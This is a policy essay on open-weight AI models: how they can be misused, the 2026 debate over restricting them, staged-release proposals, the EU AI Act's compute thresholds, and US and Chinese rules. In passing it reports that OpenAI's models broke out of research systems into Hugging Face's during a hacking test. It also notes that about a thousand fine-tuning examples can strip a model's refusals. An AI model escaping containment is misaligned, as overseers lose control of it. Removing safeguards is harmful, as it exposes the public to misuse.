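People who never go online can't benefit from AI, but its misuse can still harm them. A fraudster abroad can use an open model to write thousands of text messages in Swahili and send them to people with basic phones. The language skills that help Sunflower advise farmers could also help a stranger pose convincingly as a bank or a relative.

The evidence that poorer countries suffer more is mostly indirect. Almost half of internet users or potential users in some of these countries may lack basic digital skills, and people with little experience online may be easier to deceive. But richer people have more money to steal, so criminals also have good reason to target wealthy countries. Still, losing $50 can hurt a family with no savings more than a much larger loss would hurt a rich one.

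Keeping models closed would not remove this risk. The fake dating agency in Cambodia, for example, used a hosted OpenAI model, and closing the agency's accounts still left local police and banks to deal with any victims.

Software flaws create a similar problem. For example, when the maintainers of the health data system DHIS2 fix a flaw, each ministry still has to install the update, and a ministry with few technical staff may keep running the vulnerable version for months. It could use an open model to check its own systems, but only if someone there had the time and skill to do so.

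张 reports that projects in Kenya plan to use DeepSeek's technology against telephone fraud. A telephone company could run a small open model on its own machines to look for suspicious messages without sending customers' texts abroad. It would need to test the model on local scams, because a model that works well in English could miss fraud in Swahili or block honest messages about money.

Users of DeepSeek's free app face a different risk because they send their questions to a foreign company. Several governments have tried to limit its use over alleged security risks, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude. If this is true, users may not know which companies see what they write. Running the published weights locally would avoid the risk, but most of the people who rely on the free app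 cannot afford the hardware.

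## The policy dispute over open weights and the rules so far

No government stopped DeepSeek from publishing its models, but in the summer of 2026 American officials began to ask whether such releases should be stopped. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and some officials were reportedly considering a ban on its use by US companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies responded by urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to join them.

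### The case for open release

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that American companies should be free to use any good open model. "These Chinese models are excellent," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). On 24 July he shared Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories that day, according to Fortune (2026). By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

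The signatories argue mainly against concentrating power in a few companies. If those companies control all the advanced models, a failure or policy change at one affects everyone who depends on it. Published weights let other companies compete to host and adapt a model, and let customers keep their data and whatever they build. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing "mass concentration of power" the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The export order that shut down Fable in June had just shown how suddenly customers can lose a hosted model.

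They also argue that open models make people safer, because outside researchers can study them and defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They gained an example that July, when OpenAI's models broke out of its research systems and into Hugging Face's during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had to use an open model to analyse the attack, because its questions triggered the security filters on closed models.

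This side takes its standard of proof from Kapoor and colleagues, who say critics should show what a release adds to existing risks. The letter's signatories also want protections based on demonstrated harms. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but think a ban would be the wrong response.

Many of the companies in this dispute would profit from a policy that favors open weights. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, but open models create many more potential buyers. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers that people use to run open models. OpenAI has less to gain, since it keeps its strongest models closed.

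### The case for keeping the most capable models hosted

Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replying to the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Under such a rule, a developer would presumably have to keep a model on its own servers if the model proved dangerous without its safeguards.

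He worries that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and he thinks the danger is greatest in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending the population would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and proposes that the public should never be able to download the most capable models. It sorts models into three tiers by their abilities, autonomy, the fields they affect, and their purpose and safety record. A model goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer could not get a dangerous model into a lower tier by describing it as educational. Small teaching models would be fully open. The paper's best argument is that a regulator can test the model a developer plans to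 publish, but nobody has to test the altered versions other people will soon make by retraining it, merging it with other models and connecting it to new tools.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised a related concern in *The Defender's Window*, the August post that warned about GLM-5.3. He wrote that OpenAI had limited its hacking tools to trusted defenders to give them an advantage, but that open models were now only a few months behind. He urged organisations to use AI to find and repair their own flaws first, but didn't ask anyone to withhold GLM-5.3. OpenAI had also signed the letter defending open weights.

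OpenAI and Anthropic both sell hosted models, and Brockman's advice includes using OpenAI's products. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which would both hold back Anthropic's competitors. He points out that he opposed a ban on Chinese models even though it would have protected American companies from competition. Even so, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers as much weaker than a rival proposal in Congress. Hashim added that the bill would arguably make it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

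### The case for opening in stages

Thinking Machines, which publishes models, doesn't think a developer has to choose between hosting a model permanently and publishing it at once. Thinking Machines proposes that at each step a developer should choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports. Each kind of access has its own purpose:

- Trusted defenders query the model early, so they can find and patch flaws before attackers have the same tool.
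- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protections. The winners of a US military research agency's security contest, for example, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
- Vetted researchers examine its internal workings and test how dangerous it could become.
- The public uses it under monitoring, which shows how people try to misuse it while the developer can still stop them.

A developer may later publish the weights, but this isn't automatic. For example, it might wait until hospitals and power companies have improved their defences.

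Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, make a similar proposal for governments as well as companies. They want a developer to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it. They also point out that the main weakness of leaving this to companies is that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Z.AI's framework for staged release, for instance, does not bind other companies.

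Staging is a compromise that leaves open the hardest decision, which is when to move a model to the next stage. Thinking Machines has not settled what evidence should justify that move or how to measure whether society is ready. A developer could therefore keep a model at the monitored stage for years or go through every stage in two weeks. The company also has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the intermediate stages, through Tinker.

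### Whether equal access helps defenders

Supporters of open release often compare models with open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. The comparison works for research, since outsiders discovered how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, but fixes help less than they do in software because people who misuse a model have no reason to install a safer version.

Amodei doubts that giving everyone the same model helps defenders more than attackers. For software, that depends on how fast people make and install patches. A patch is easy to copy, so one good patch can protect millions of computers. Brockman expects AI to eventually favour defenders by writing safer code and proving that programs are secure. For now, patching is the bottleneck, as Project Glasswing showed, and an attacker with an equally good model can look for flaws that nobody has patched.

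Defenders against biological attacks have no equivalent of a quick software patch, so giving attackers and defenders equal access to a model probably helps attackers more. But biology is also where leaving knowledge out of the training data has worked best. A developer could therefore have good reason to publish a strong general model trained without the dangerous biology. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, so disputes over future releases will probably focus on hacking.

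Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers the Hugging Face incident evidence against relying on closed models. Supporters of vetted access can answer that the filters failed only because Hugging Face's investigators lacked approval, and Brockman advises security teams to apply for approval before an emergency. That would help a large company with a security department, but a small hospital that has never heard of the programme would still be blocked on the day of an attack. It could use an open model immediately if it had the skills to run one or a host to run it.

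### Restricting models while other countries publish

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would leave the market for open models to China. Most of the capable ones are already Chinese. People abroad would keep using them, and criminals could download them anywhere. The Next Web similarly argues that restrictions in general take an ability away only from people who follow the rules.

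This is a strong argument against banning the use of models that are already public. Amodei accepts it because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The argument is weaker against a rule on what developers publish. Keeping a leading model's weights private delays attackers while the capability gap lasts, even if other countries allow open release. Once a foreign developer publishes an equal model, the restriction achieves very little.

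Amodei prefers to slow foreign developers by limiting their access to advanced chips. He argues that China can't make enough of these chips itself to overtake the United States, and that distillation explains how Chinese models have stayed within a few months of American ones. Outsiders can't easily test the claim about distillation.

Hedlin wants the United States to compete instead. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet targets for performance and safety. American researchers could then share better safeguards with China, as they once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The United States would also find it easier to negotiate common limits if it had strong open models of its own, because both sides would be giving something up. The plan's weakness is that no safeguard yet stops a determined person with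 the weights from retraining a model, so the program might produce more capable open models long before it produces safe ones.

International agreement would make restrictions more effective. Amodei believes testing has to be global to work, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten China too.

### Weighing misuse against concentrated power

Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but doubts that publishing weights does much about it. In an exchange on X, he argued that open weights mostly shift power towards the companies with the most chips, many of which are the leading AI developers. He would rather limit companies through fair rules that apply more strictly to the largest, and cites SB 53, a California safety law that exempts smaller developers.

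The cost of hardware supports part of his argument, but people who rent an open model can still choose between hosts. Rules also depend on who writes them. Anthropic's draft bill shows that a leading company can try to shape the rules that will govern it, and the June export order shows that a government can itself cut off people's access.

Nobody has a good way to compare these harms. Misuse can kill people in a single attack, while concentrated power may do its damage slowly and be just as hard to reverse. The comparison also changes with a model's capabilities. Microsoft's letter recommends cheaper, specialised models for most everyday tasks and the most advanced models only for the hardest problems. If that is right, open models somewhat behind the best can provide most of the competition and independence the letter's signatories want. This weakens the case for publishing the strongest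 models, but not every weaker model is safe, since GLM-5.3 could build working attacks even though it was months behind the leaders.

The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want evidence of harm before governments restrict a model, while Amodei and the supporters of staged release want evidence about the danger before a developer publishes one. Waiting for harm makes sense when a government can correct a mistake afterwards, which it can't do once weights are published. Requiring proof of safety is also a problem, because current tests can't provide it. The results of worst-case fine-tuning tests are the most useful evidence available to either side.

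### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most developed binding rules. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, since August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

Open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use, so a model can have open weights and still fall outside the Act's exemption.

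A model with systemic risk loses the exemption altogether. The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The training calculations for a model that uses all its weights on every token are roughly

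6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, just above the threshold.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also become its provider, with legal duties for the changes they make. The guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the calculations used to train the original. For the model in this example, that is 4 × 10^24 calculations, enough to fine-tune it on about 6.7 trillion tokens. Removing its refusals might take 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or about one 13-millionth of that amount. The rule sensibly spares small companies and charities these duties when they adapt a model to their own language. But it also means that a person who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result would almost never count as its provider.

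The original developer therefore remains responsible for anticipating such changes. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges how hard open models are to monitor. The code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, carry out its own tests and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For published weights, a recall could remove the official download page and stop European companies from selling access, but it could not erase private copies.

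### US proposals from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* describes the agency's plan as collecting evidence, evaluating it and then acting if necessary. The NTIA weighed the marginal risk of open models against their benefits, much as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended. It gave this advice well before any open model could build attacks like GLM-5.3's.

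California lawmakers tried a stricter approach the same year with a bill, SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, which worried supporters of open source because developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Lawmakers later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but the governor vetoed the bill.

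By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would make developers publish a report on a model's abilities and risks by the time they deploy it, and report serious incidents. Licensed outside organisations would check the largest developers.
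- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the tests.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, so far a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

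The sponsors have said little about open weights. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, doesn't mention them, although it promises emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. All three proposals could still have a large effect on open models, because testing or approval before release would apply whether the developer plans to host the model or publish it. A regulator would need different tests for each, though. It could count the classifiers and monitoring around a hosted model as protection, but it would have to assume that users will remove every safeguard from an open one.

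People can strip out an open model's safeguards in minutes, which is a reason to test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This testing answers a common objection, described by Tech Policy Press, that there is no point in reviewing safeguards that are so easy to remove. If the stripped model is still too weak to cause severe harm, the developer can publish it. Otherwise, the regulator has learned of the danger in time to act.

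The White House may act before Congress. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported in August that the White House planned to extend its own framework to open models once their hacking skills matched Mythos's. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 reached roughly that level within weeks, by Anthropic's measurements. But US officials can't send evaluators into Z.AI's Beijing offices or delay its releases. They could at most restrict American companies that host or use its models, which wouldn't stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights from using it.

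### China's position

China has mostly encouraged open models. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, included support for open-source communities in a national plan to spread AI through the economy. Chinese companies also have good commercial reasons to publish weights, because free weights attract foreign developers who might not trust a Chinese hosted service or be able to pay for one.

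China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing models for unexpected dangerous abilities. Because the measures govern services offered to the public in China, they give officials more control over a chatbot in Beijing than over a copy of GLM-5.3 on a server in Brazil.

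Beijing also has reasons to become more cautious. Criminals can use an open Chinese model against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as against American ones. Z.AI decided to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights and published a framework with stricter thresholds for open models, which shows that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts the argument for some limits.

### Rules that assume the developer keeps control

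Several of these rules rely on powers that a developer has only while it hosts the model. The clearest case is the July "kill switch" bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

| Rule or proposal | What it can do before the weights are public | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act (in force)** | Require testing, documentation and lower risks | Fine the developer and order a recall, which won't reach private copies |
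| **China's Interim Measures (in force)** | Control public AI services in China | Act against services in China, but not copies used abroad |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | Require a public risk report and outside checks | Require incident reports, if the developer learns of the incident |
| **MONITOR Act (bill)** | Refuse approval for release | Stop further official distribution at most |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Test the model and block its release | Order a halt, which works only for hosted copies |
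| **"Kill switch" bill** | Restrict a risky model | Shut down hosted copies only |

Incident reporting has the same problem. Anthropic could report the 2025 espionage campaign because it had the logs, but Z.AI would have no logs of an attack that used a private copy of GLM-5.3. A law that relies on developers' reports could make open models look safer than hosted ones because their developers see fewer of the attacks. Liability is also hard to assign. If a stranger retrains a published model and the copy is then used to attack a company, a court would have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the developer and how much to the stranger, who may be impossible to find.
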